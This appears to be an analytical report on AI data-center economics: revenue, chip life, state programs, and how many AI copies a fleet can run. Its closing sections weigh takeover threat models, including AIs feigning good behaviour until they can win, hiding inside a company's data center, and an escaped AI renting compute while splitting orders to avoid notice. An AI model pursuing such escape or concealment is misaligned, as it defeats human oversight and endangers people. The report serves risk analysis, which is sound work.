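If AI revenue keeps doubling every year, it can pay for a fleet built at TrendForce's 2027 rate, but investors would have to wait until 2030. Spending of $1.5 trillion a year adds 30 gigawatts a year, which would bring the fleet to about 100 gigawatts at the end of 2028, when revenue would support only 41 to 63 gigawatts. Revenue would cover the whole fleet early in 2030 if the equipment lasts six years, and near the end of that year if it lasts three. theCUBE's dates for a break, 2028 and 2029, are therefore plausible even with this revenue growth, because revenue would still fall short of the fleet's cost in both years.

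At half the pace, the fleet would reach about 70 gigawatts at the end of 2027, roughly what revenue could support at the end of 2030. After 2027, buyers would have little reason to do more than replace old chips. The number of H100 equivalents could still rise because the new chips would be better.

The flat scenario gives a smaller fleet than today's, because customers' payments for AI don't cover the cost of the current one. Advertising profits and investors' money would probably continue to pay for some of the shortfall. If companies instead finished the 30 gigawatts due in 2027, bought nothing more, and retired 20% of the fleet each year, about 36 gigawatts would remain at the end of 2030, slightly less than at the end of 2026.

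Contracts make a sudden stop less likely. Google Cloud had $514 billion of signed orders in July and expected to turn more than half into revenue within 24 months, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Parent Alphabet Hikes Spending Outlook*. That would average at least $129 billion a year, slightly above its current annual revenue rate. But some of those orders depend on AI developers' own sales.

### Why the forecasts differ

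The largest disagreement is over how much work AI can take over and what employers will pay for it. Wages make up roughly half of the world's annual output of about $120 trillion. If employers paid a quarter as much for AI as they used to pay people for the same work, $4.4 trillion of AI revenue would represent work that once earned $17.6 trillion in wages, or nearly 30% of the world total. If they paid half as much, the share would be about 15%. Some revenue will come from work that nobody did before, which lowers these shares.

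Even if AI replaces a great deal of labor, revenue may be lower than forecast if competition between developers with similar models pushes prices down and customers keep most of the savings. The high projections therefore depend on both wide use and a price that stays well above zero.

Chip life is the next most important factor. Shortening it from six years to three raises the revenue needed per gigawatt by about half, and theCUBE assumes a replacement cycle in that range. Borrowing costs have a smaller effect. Raising the required return from 10% to 18%, about the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in November, increases the yearly cost of a gigawatt with six-year chips by about 30%.

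Lenders can do more harm by refusing to lend at all. In 2025, JPMorgan estimated that AI data centers would need about $1.5 trillion of investment-grade bonds over five years, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025). The nine cloud companies now expect to spend more than that in a little over a year. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia is trying to increase the supply of credit by making AI hardware acceptable as collateral. That would also expose more lenders to a fall in the value of old chips.

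### Demand, power, memory and permits

If revenue doubles every year, supply is likely to limit the fleet's growth before demand does. Memory is the first limit. In one recent quarter, Micron raised its shipments by only a few percent while its price per unit of memory rose by more than 60%, according to theCUBE. Chipmakers can expand memory and packaging within a few years, but new transmission lines and grid connections can take a decade, so power and sites would probably become the tighter limit toward 2030.

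Permits could tighten that limit further. According to MacCarthy, by October Texas and New York had halted construction of new AI data centers, and Pennsylvania and Oregon had restricted it. He also cites $260 billion in cancelled projects in 2026. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that is about 5 gigawatts, as much as Morgan Stanley's estimate of the shortfall for 2027. Some of the cancelled projects may have been "phantom" projects that nobody would have finished. SemiAnalysis still expects data center capacity to double in 2027.

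If revenue grows half as fast, power, memory and permits would limit the fleet through 2027, and demand would become the limit in 2028 or soon after. If revenue stops growing, demand would become the limit as soon as companies finish what they have already ordered. A permit freeze would then have little effect on the size of the fleet.

Even strong demand could not sustain the past growth of the fleet's computing power. If it kept growing 3.3-fold a year through 2030, the world would have nearly 6 billion H100 equivalents. At 1.5 million per gigawatt, they would need about 4,000 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity use today. Unless chips become many times more efficient, growth will have to slow well before then.

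## Capacity built by governments and companies that do not wait for customers

The projections to 2030 assume that AI revenue must eventually cover the cost of the chips. But a government that wants AI for military or economic power can pay for chips with taxes, and a rich company that fears falling behind can pay with money from its other businesses. Step 2 of the argument, that companies build capacity based on the revenue they expect from AI, does not hold for these builders. How much this matters depends on how many chips they own and how well those chips run AI models.

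### Replacing customers or lowering costs

State money allows capacity to grow without paying customers only when it replaces their payments. Many programs only reduce the amount that customers have to cover. The table uses the earlier example of $100 billion of chips with a five-year life and a 10% return, and excludes running costs.

| State support | Yearly capital cost left for customers |
|---|---|
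| None | $26 billion |
| A loan at 3% interest, replacing money that required a 10% return | $22 billion |
| A grant for 34% of the price | $17 billion |
| The state buys all the chips | None |

An operator with a loan or a partial grant still goes bankrupt if nobody uses its chips. Cheap electricity helps even less. Electricity makes up only about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt data center, according to an estimate cited in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, by Irene and Nick of the newsletter ChinaTalk.

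A government can also be the customer, for example by buying AI services for its ministries. The operator's revenue then depends on a budget decision rather than on adoption across the economy.

### The main state programs

The table shows the main programs as of late 2026, except for the European, Indian and American entries, which date from early 2026 or before. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, roughly the peak speed of a thousand H100s.

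| Program | Announced | Running | Who pays | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's national computing network | About $600 billion of new investment from 2026 to 2030 | 2,185 exaflops of AI computing power in the whole country | Mostly companies, with some central and local state money | Technology companies, researchers and local governments |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt, within a 5-gigawatt plan | First 200 megawatts almost finished | The Emirati company G42 and American partners | OpenAI, Emirati agencies and firms |
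| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034 | Nvidia and AMD clusters, with 14 megawatts more due in late 2026 | Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, increasingly with outside investors | Saudi agencies and firms, Adobe |
| EU AI gigafactories | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | None | Mostly private investors | European companies and researchers |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 58,000 GPUs | More than 38,000 GPUs | Private owners, with the government covering up to 40% of users' costs | Startups, universities and agencies |
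| US Department of Energy | 110,000 Nvidia GPUs at one laboratory, plus AMD systems at another | About 145,000 older accelerators in three supercomputers | Taxpayers, joined by companies for the new systems | Scientists and nuclear weapons laboratories |

The Gulf programs have the clearest political motives, but both also look for tenants. G42, which leads Stargate UAE, is part of the business empire of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser. In return for Nvidia chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's government and energy companies have signed agreements to use OpenAI's technology,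 and that regional funds may invest in the company. The same state interests could therefore pay for the chips, buy the output and own part of the developer.

Construction of Stargate UAE continued after Iranian drones and missiles damaged Amazon data centers in the region in March 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. The rest of the 5 gigawatts may move from one campus to several sites, some underground.

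Humain intends to sign customers before it builds, then use their contracts to attract investors, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The neocloud Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for half of the first 100 megawatts at one site. Humain has also expanded its Nvidia order to as much as 84 megawatts and reserved 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, as The National reports in *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That order covers only 5% of the 1.7 gigawatts Humain wants in 2027, although Humain also buys chips from AMD and Qualcomm. Humain is state-owned, but its practice of waiting for customers fits the demand argument fairly well, even if its owner can wait longer than a private investor could.

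The European and Indian programs mostly lower costs. The EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the host countries must at least match that. Private investors, who will want customers, may have to provide the remaining two thirds or so. India's government selects private providers and subsidizes the startups and researchers who rent GPUs from them, but it does not own most of the GPUs in its program.

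The Department of Energy's older supercomputers come closest to a fleet without customers. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora run scientific and weapons calculations for which nobody pays by the hour. Their combined peak speed at the precision AI uses is roughly that of 110,000 H100s, or 0.4% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. In October 2025, the department announced two new Nvidia systems at Argonne National Laboratory, with companies sharing the investment. The Defense Department buys much of its AI from commercial suppliers. It awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. At their maximum, these contracts total about 0.3% of the industry's present yearly revenue. Classified systems could add an unknown amount to these figures.

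### China's investment

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, cited an estimate in July 2026 that the computing network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new investment over five years, or about $120 billion a year. ifeng's *4万亿元，算力网建设，迎来明确信号* (2026) reports that the agency expects most of it to come from companies. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are on course to spend about $100 billion in 2026, according to World Journal, so the plan may largely describe spending that commercial companies would have done anyway. Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers China's data center investment low relative to American spending.

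The state still has a larger role in China than in the US. State-owned telecom carriers own about a third of the country's data center capacity, as Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. But ownership is a poor guide to who uses a data center. ByteDance, a private company, occupies about a fifth of the national total and rents nearly all of it.

Some state-backed capacity serves public purposes. A cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made accelerators in Zhengzhou supports more than 300 kinds of computing task in fields such as new materials and drug research, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*. A government could keep such a cluster running through a slump in AI sales.

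### Why many Chinese centers stood idle

China had more than 500 AI computing centers in use by June 2026, and almost 400 more under construction or planned. Local governments built many of them after Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute," a plan to move data centers to the country's interior. The planners had aims that did not require customers for AI. They wanted to relieve crowded eastern cities and develop poorer regions, and an analyst explains in The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* that data centers could also use wind and solar power that would otherwise go unused in the west.

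The plan also drew in speculators, according to Sixth Tone. Developing Telecoms reports that central government spending on data center projects rose roughly tenfold in 2024, to 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion), and that builders cancelled more than 100 projects that year. By July 2025, there was so much surplus capacity that Beijing had begun a national review and was planning a state-run cloud service to sell it, according to Malay Mail (2025).

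Local governments judged projects by the money invested, the number of racks and the theoretical speed, while corporate customers cared about the cost of inference and how many hours of useful work they could get. 赛格大道's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) attributes the empty centers to a decision process that worked smoothly but was aimed at the wrong targets. One rural county in Shandong planned a 1.5 billion yuan center.

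In 2023 and 2024 the builders planned for companies that would train large models from scratch, but most companies wanted inference or small adjustments to existing models. Many western sites could not meet the government's target of a 20-millisecond network delay, according to Tom's Hardware. Some sites used Nvidia's software and others Huawei's, which made it hard to combine them into one cloud.

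Chip quality was probably the largest obstacle. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reports that government-built centers often had to use domestic hardware and software together. Goldman Sachs estimated in July 2026 that, for the same computing power, Chinese accelerators cost two to four times as much as imported ones and used roughly three to ten times as much electricity. In late 2025, the Financial Times reported that some provinces were halving the power bills of large data centers that used domestic chips. Even with that discount, electricity for the same work would cost more than with imported chips.

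Meanwhile, advanced capacity was scarce. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost no accelerators in the company's cloud were idle. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes shortages of advanced computing alongside idle lower-grade chips. The city of Ulanqab, a hub in the same state plan, attracted DeepSeek and other large tenants because it had cheap power and was near Beijing. State-directed sites could attract tenants, but state direction could not make up for bad chips or a poor location.

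### How much inference the idle chips could supply

Reports of the idle share vary widely because they measure different things. A figure of 80% that circulated in 2026 came from a JPMorgan report and combined ordinary data centers with AI centers, as the commentary account 心智观察所 (2026) points out in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题*. Rack occupancy across the country was 71.4% at the end of June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026). But empty racks contain no chips, so they add no inference capacity. At one western center, fewer than half the racks were filled, and the installed servers were busy less than 30% of the time. The center therefore did less than 15% of the work it could have done with every rack filled and every server busy, but its spare capacity was only the idle time of the installed servers.

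Chinese AI centers offered about 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025, and users took 1.4 billion, or 36.8%, according to CAICT, a government research institute. A card-hour is one accelerator available for one hour. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year, the centers offered the equivalent of about 434,000 accelerators available all year, of which 274,000 were idle.

CAICT's count covers about half of the national fleet or less. China's official total grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, so it was about 790 exaflops in June 2025. That would take 790,000 accelerators even if each were as fast as an H100, and most were slower. The count could also overrepresent the centers with the most trouble finding customers.

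Goldman Sachs estimated that a server with Huawei's 910B or 910C chips produces a sixth to a third as many tokens a day as one with Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China. If all 274,000 idle accelerators performed like these Huawei chips, they could do the work of 46,000 to 91,000 H800s. That was 0.5% to 1% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2025. Idle chips outside CAICT's count would raise the figure, but probably not many times over, because the biggest Chinese companies were short of capacity.

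With 36.8% of card-hours in use and each card producing a sixth to a third as much as an H800, the centers delivered between 6% and 12% of the output of the same number of fully used H800s. This is a rough guide to how much to discount state capacity of this kind. A government with its own work for the chips could eliminate much of the idle time, but it could not quickly make up for the slow hardware.

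Some of the obstacles would also matter less to a government than to customers. Network delay, for example, hardly matters for agents working on long tasks. Memory is a more serious limit, because a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight needs at least 16 of Huawei's 910B chips, which hold 64 gigabytes each. A center with incompatible or poorly connected servers may therefore be able to run only smaller models.

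Beijing has responded by again tying data center construction to demand. Large projects now need central approval before construction, and operators in the national hubs must keep their data centers sufficiently busy, Inc. Russia reports. In October 2026, President Xi Jinping warned against blind competition and development that ignored local conditions. A month later, a Communist Party journal warned that data centers without business could strain local state finances. Local governments have long carried heavy debts, so they cannot support empty centers indefinitely. The measures took several years to arrive, but they suggest that even a government willing to build ahead of customers eventually wants its data centers to have them.

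### Companies that would rather overbuild

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, gave the best-known private-sector version of this reasoning on an earnings call on 23 July 2024, when he said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing." He added that Google could find other uses for any surplus infrastructure.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Bloomberg the same month that many companies might be building too much, but that falling behind would leave a company badly placed in the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. A month later he told investors that if Meta had overbuilt, it would use the extra chips in its existing business and, at worst, build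 more slowly until it needed them all.

These statements describe companies that care about revenue but accept a high risk of surplus. Both men expected AI to be worth a great deal eventually. Their tolerance for surplus shows why a disappointing year of AI sales might not change such a company's orders. Even in Zuckerberg's worst case, the existing chips would stay in place.

Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as Google's founders do at Alphabet, so other shareholders cannot remove him, but they can sell their shares. In 2022, while Meta was spending heavily on virtual reality, its shares lost almost two thirds of their value. Meta had planned $34 billion to $39 billion of capital expenditure for 2023 but spent about $28 billion. Its virtual reality division still lost more in 2023 than in 2022. Investors' displeasure apparently led Meta to cut its total spending within a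 year but did not make Zuckerberg give up the project he cared about most.

Meta has less room to overbuild now because the sums are larger. Analysts expected it to spend about $212 billion in 2027. Its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $258 billion. If a little over half of that remains as cash from operations, as in 2024 and 2025, Meta would have about $142 billion a year and need another $70 billion. The share sales it has announced or planned, up to $95 billion, would cover that gap for about 16 months, or a little over two years if revenue were 20% higher. Meta could also borrow, so it could probably overbuild against investors' wishes for two or three years, but not for ten.

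A builder without a profitable older business, such as a neocloud, has less time because it depends on lenders.

### The share that does not need customers

If AI computing power kept growing at the rate Epoch AI measured, the world had the equivalent of about 27 million H100s in mid-2026. The table gives estimates of how much of this capacity governments would keep running without commercial customers.

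| Capacity | Low estimate, H100 equivalents | High estimate, H100 equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese central and local state | 0.2 million | 1.1 million | 10% to 50% of the official total |
| US government laboratories | 0.1 million | 0.4 million | Three existing supercomputers, plus the new Argonne systems in the high case |
| Gulf states | None | 0.3 million | Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts in the high case |
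| Europe, India, other countries and secret systems | 0.1 million | 0.5 million | Known public supercomputers, plus a guess for the rest |
| Total | 0.4 million | 2.3 million | |
| Share of the world total | 1.5% | 8.5% | |

The Chinese row has the largest effect on the result and is also the least certain. State carriers own a third of the country's data centers, but they rent much of that space to companies, so ownership overstates how much capacity could operate without customers. The official total also counts theoretical speed, which overstates the capacity of chips that perform poorly in practice. The result could instead be too low if secret military systems are larger than the guess allows, which they may be.

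Private overbuilding could add more capacity than all the governments combined. The four largest American builders plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If Microsoft spends all year at its third-quarter rate, subtracting its spending and the amounts planned by Amazon and Alphabet leaves about $129 billion for Meta, or 13% of the spending by the nine largest cloud companies. If Meta has a similar share of the world's chips and all of its capacity counts as independent of AI customers, the total independent share rises to between 15% and 22%.

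That count is generous, because Meta's chips also help to sell advertisements. Including Google and the developers' research chips would raise the share much further, but those companies expect to earn the money back from AI. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how we classify the builders' motives, and only a long slump would show which of them keep building. On present evidence, most of the fleet belongs to owners who will eventually need revenue.

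### What an emergency program could add

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program are common models for a national AI effort. Each cost about 0.4% of US economic output in its most expensive year, according to a 2009 report by the Congressional Research Service. With US output at about $32 trillion, that share would now be about $130 billion a year.

The four largest American builders already spend more than five times as much as an Apollo-sized program would. At $50 billion per gigawatt, such a program would add about 2.6 gigawatts a year, while the nine largest cloud companies' 2026 spending could buy 19. That would be a large purchase for a single owner but would not greatly change the world's total capacity. China's planned network, at about $120 billion a year, is larger relative to Chinese output than Apollo was to American output, though most of the money is private.

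A war could justify far more spending. The US spent over a third of its output on the military at the height of the Second World War. Spending 5% of output on AI today would come to $1.6 trillion a year, enough for 32 gigawatts at current prices. But chip factories, memory makers and power companies could not fill such an order quickly, so much of the early money would push up prices or divert chips from commercial buyers. Even the Manhattan Project took about three years from the Army's takeover to the first test explosion.

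Taking over existing chips would be much faster than building new ones. In 1942, the US government stopped civilian car production so that the factories could make military equipment, and a government in an emergency could similarly claim data centers. Claiming a fifth of the present fleet would provide about 8 gigawatts, three times what an Apollo-sized program would add in a year. The government would need the cooperation of the people who run the centers, and it would take capacity from firms that use it. It would also rely on a fleet that commercial demand had largely paid for.

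## How many AI copies a given fleet can run

How many copies a fleet can run depends on the model and on how fast each copy works. The basic relation is

copies = tokens the fleet produces per second / tokens each copy uses per second

A fleet that produces 50 million tokens a second can run a million copies at 50 tokens a second each. The fleet's total output would be lower if each copy had to run faster.

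### The cost of an always-on copy

The number of copies can also be calculated from a budget. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second, day and night, writes about 1.58 billion tokens a year. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* lists GPT-5's price as $10 per million output tokens. At that price, one copy costs about $15,800 a year, and a budget of $100 billion a year pays for about 6.3 million copies.

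Customers pay that price, but a developer running its own models pays only the cost of serving them. Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 was 6.84 times its serving costs. At that ratio, a copy that sells for $15,800 a year costs the developer about $2,300, and $100 billion would run about 43 million copies for a year.

Agents use more compute than this because they repeatedly reread earlier conversation. One consultancy found that such rereading made up 96% of the input its agents sent to Claude Code in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

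*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The table assumes that an input token always costs a fifth as much as an output token and that caching cuts the price of repeated input by 90%.

| What the copy does | Yearly cost | Copies for $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 50 tokens a second at $10 per million | $15,800 | 6.3 million |
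| Uses a larger model, at $25 per million | $39,400 | 2.5 million |
| Rereads 100,000 cached tokens for every 1,000 it writes, at $10 per million | $47,300 | 2.1 million |
| Does the same without caching | $331,000 | 300,000 |
| Reasons with ten times as many tokens per task, and writes 500 a second to keep up | $158,000 | 630,000 |

In the last row, the operator could instead keep each copy at 50 tokens a second. The budget would still support 6.3 million copies, but each would finish a tenth as many tasks.

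Real research agents have been at the expensive end of this range. The LessWrong post reports that Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each agent in an experiment with automated AI researchers. At that rate, one agent running all year costs about $193,000, so $100 billion would pay for about 520,000 agents for a year.

### Memory

Caching reduces calculation, but the cached data has to stay in memory that the chips can access quickly, so the amount of memory can limit the number of copies before calculating speed does.

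Nvidia's GB200 rack, a cabinet of 72 linked accelerators, has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. If a model's weights fill 0.6 terabytes and each copy's saved data takes 10 gigabytes, the rack has room for 1,280 copies. To write one more token for every copy, the chips must read roughly everything in memory once. They can read 576 terabytes a second, so each copy can write at most about 43 tokens a second.

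Epoch AI counts about 27,000 of these racks sold to date, and 21,000 GB300 racks, which have more memory. Under the same assumptions, they could together hold about 77 million copies, although copies on full GB300 racks would run more slowly. If each copy needed 50 gigabytes, the racks could hold only about 15 million.

The number of AI agents the world can run has recently grown faster than its computing power because newer chips have much more memory and read it faster. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing speed grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The estimate assumes agents with 262,000 tokens of saved context (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). In theory, one GB300 chip matches eight H200s on that workload, but in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half its predicted output.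 Epoch AI expects growth to slow because Nvidia's next generation of chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

### Published estimates

Karnofsky gets his figure of several hundred million copies by dividing the computation needed to train a model by the computation needed to run it. Cold Takes assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations to train and 10^14 a second to run. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. If training took a year, the same chips could run about 300 million copies at once, or four times as many if it took three months.

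Karnofsky's estimate that running one AI copy takes 10^14 calculations a second still looks reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 billion to 600 billion calculations per token, or 5 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^13 a second at 50 tokens a second. If the chips reach 10% of their peak speed while serving users, each copy needs chips with a peak speed of 5 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 calculations a second, a range that includes Karnofsky's figure.

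Even the world's whole stock of AI chips in mid-2026, about 27 million H100 equivalents, would need nearly three years at 40% of peak speed to do the 10^30 calculations in Karnofsky's training run. Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast* that a leading developer would finish a run of 4 × 10^27 calculations in early 2026. For a run of that size, Karnofsky's method gives about 1.3 million copies for a year.

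Dean's forecast provides the hardware figures for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Dean expects the leading company to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year, though the forecast's summary gives about a million copies for the later date. These copies use only 6% of the company's computing power, and the research team could choose to run more copies or faster ones. A thousand of the specialized chips that Dean expects could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350.

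The scenario's power forecast has held up well so far. Dean forecasts about 10 gigawatts for the leading company at the end of 2027, and OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts that year, according to Epoch AI. The assumed context of 20,000 tokens now looks too short for an agent. If each copy had a context of 262,000 tokens, the memory that holds 440 copies in Dean's example would hold about 34.

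In 2025, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day by combining two calculations, one based on its inference hardware (about 480,000 H100 equivalents) and the other on the number of ChatGPT messages. Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens amount to a day of human work, which gave about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. If OpenAI's capacity has since grown 4.6-fold, like the world's, the central figure would now be about 32 million. That figure covers only tasks that the models can already do.

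A more recent Epoch AI report, by Jason Li, counts copies across the world's fleet. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the report finds that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open models.

A rough check with rental prices supports the frontier range. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel put the cost of renting a gigawatt at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. If the world has 70 gigawatts at the end of 2027, renting all of it would cost $700 billion to $910 billion a year, or between $4,100 and $27,600 per agent. That range includes the $15,800 calculated above.

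### Why the first copies may be few

All these counts fall if each copy has to think longer. Toby Ord argues on Forethought that developers can improve a model by training it more or by giving it more computing power for each task, and that only the second method makes every copy more expensive. If developers rely on that method, the first AI to match human ability may arrive in small numbers and at a high price. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes this from using long reasoning during training to produce better examples for the model to learn from, which adds to the cost of training but may leave the finished model cheap to run.

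*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* applies Ord's point to Karnofsky's argument. OpenAI's o3 model cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting. If the first human-level systems cost that much to run, a developer could not cheaply run hundreds of millions of copies after an expensive training run.

The effect may not last long. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a $3,000 task costs about $230 after one year and $18 after two, and the decline offsets a hundredfold increase in cost per copy in less than two years. Part of the decline may come from thinner margins, which lower prices without freeing any chips. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for the months just after a jump in ability, before new chips arrive.

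### From copies to human workers

Let N be the number of copies, v the work each does in an hour compared with a person, h its working hours compared with a person's, and q the share of its work that is good enough to use. Then

human-equivalent workers = N × v × h × q

A copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour job, so h is 4.2. In practice h can be much lower. Ramp's weekend figures suggest that most agents still wait for someone to give them work.

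A copy's speed is harder to compare with a person's. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, a copy writing 50 tokens a second works about six times as fast as a person. But on software tasks from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a copy writing 180,000 tokens an hour does between 0.18 and 1.8 hours of human work each hour.

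The table applies the METR range to the earlier counts. It assumes that copies never stop, that all their work is usable, and that every model uses as many tokens per task as GPT-5. The two Epoch AI rows also assume 50 tokens a second.

| Fleet or budget | Copies | Workers at 1 million tokens per human hour | Workers at 100,000 tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion a year at $10 per million tokens | 6.3 million | 5 million | 48 million |
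| Dean's forecast for late 2027 | 600,000 | 4 million | 39 million |
| Epoch AI's low estimate for chips shipped through 2027 | 33 million | 25 million | 250 million |
| Epoch AI's high estimate | 171 million | 129 million | 1.3 billion |

Dean's 600,000 fast copies do nearly as much work as 6.3 million slow ones, so the number of copies alone can be a misleading measure of a fleet's capacity. Fast copies have an advantage when each step of a job depends on the one before it, but not when the job divides into separate parts.

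Even the number of tokens per task is uncertain. Lee, in *AI’s memory boom faces a costly reality check*, cites research in which the same model's token use on the same problem varied 30-fold.

Errors can sharply reduce all of these figures. A copy that gets each step right 99% of the time completes only 37% of 100-step tasks unless it can find and correct its mistakes. Checking the work takes more computing power or human time. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee. A million copies that need constant supervision could do less useful work than a much smaller number that don't.

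### Takeover by numbers

In the strongest form of Karnofsky's argument, human-level AIs behave well while their numbers grow, then turn on humanity together once they expect to win. People might notice warning signs but still have little time to act, as in many revolutions.

This argument relies on an AI population comparable to humanity's, so a limit on the fleet weakens it considerably. Running one copy for each of the roughly 5 billion people of working age, at $15,800 per copy, would cost $79 trillion a year, about two thirds of the world's output. Even if each copy did the work of 7.6 people, the top of the METR range, matching that workforce would cost about $10 trillion a year. Customers currently pay about $275 billion a year for AI.

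The protection depends on the price staying high. If the price of human-level AI fell 13-fold a year, the $79 trillion would shrink to about $6 trillion after one year and less than $500 billion after two. Demand would then have to limit the fleet much more to keep the number of copies small.

AIs might also need to outnumber people in only certain fields. Karnofsky mentions cybersecurity, where a large population of AIs could look for ways to take over weapons and other systems faster than human specialists could secure them. A few million copies might be enough, and the current fleet can probably run that many.

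Karnofsky also expects AIs to need a base that people can't shut down, and suggests that a huge population could fit in a small space, perhaps underground. Epoch AI's range implies roughly 0.5 million to 2.4 million frontier agents per gigawatt, so a 300-megawatt site like Colossus 1 would hold between 140,000 and 730,000. These figures make a secret base for hundreds of millions of frontier agents implausible. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs could hide inside a company's own data center while appearing to do their assigned work, which would be easier.

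### A few able or well-placed systems

The older argument, which Karnofsky credits to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, relies on ability. A system far better than people at hacking, persuasion or weapons design might need to succeed only once. It could break into computers that other people paid for, or design a weapon that spreads by itself. More human defenders would not help much if none of them could understand what it was doing.

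This argument holds almost as well for a small fleet. A system a thousand times as expensive as the always-on copy would still cost only about $16 million a year. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* therefore places less weight on the risk from large numbers of ordinary AIs when inference is expensive, and slightly more on the risk from a few of exceptional quality.

Other systems of ordinary ability could do great harm because of their position, such as managing a developer's servers, training their successors or advising a head of government. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines up to five companies that each run a million copies of their best few models. He counts these as only about ten minds, because copies of one model share the same values. A hidden flaw in one model could then affect every important post its copies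 held. Limiting the fleet would protect people only if it kept the model out of those posts, but companies short of chips would probably reserve the chips they had for their most important work.

### Copies that earn money or speed up research

A takeover could also begin with a few copies and grow. In Karnofsky's scenario, for example, a single escaped AI finds human helpers and uses its earnings to rent more machines. It might look to outsiders like a group of people running a trading firm. If every copy earned twice its running cost each month and spent it all on running copies, the number of copies would double monthly, and a thousand would become about a million in ten months.

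A million copies at $15,800 each would need about $16 billion of computing power a year, nearly as much as Anthropic was spending in early 2026. Suppliers would notice a new customer of that size unless it split its orders among many companies. Growth would also be harder in a shortage, because rents would rise and other customers would have reserved most of the chips. After a crash, idle chips would be cheap and their owners might ask customers fewer questions. So a limit on the fleet weakens this argument only while paying customers keep the chips busy.

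AI research needs even fewer copies. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people. Running that many research agents at $22 an hour each would cost about $1.9 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what Anthropic was spending on training, research and internal use in early 2026. In the strongest version of the argument, these copies find methods that produce better and cheaper copies, until a small group has the abilities that Bostrom feared. Dean forecasts that AI research will reach 4 times the human pace in early 2027 and 2,000 times by the end of that year.

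More researchers may not have such an effect. Naam concludes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that parallel agents solve many problems faster but help much less with harder ones, though he acknowledges that there is little experimental data. Large groups of agents can still do damage, as those that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 did. But research depends more on new ideas than such attacks do, and Epoch AI has also argued that progress may slow because it is hard to divide the work and combine the results.

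A smaller fleet would slow this kind of research mainly by limiting experiments. In Dean's forecast, the company devotes 35% of its computing power to experiments by late 2027 and only 6% to running the AI researchers, because extra researchers would have too little computing power to test their ideas. If a fall in demand halved the company's chips, it would still have plenty of AI researchers but only half as much computing power for their experiments.

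## Whether a large fleet means that AI is widely used

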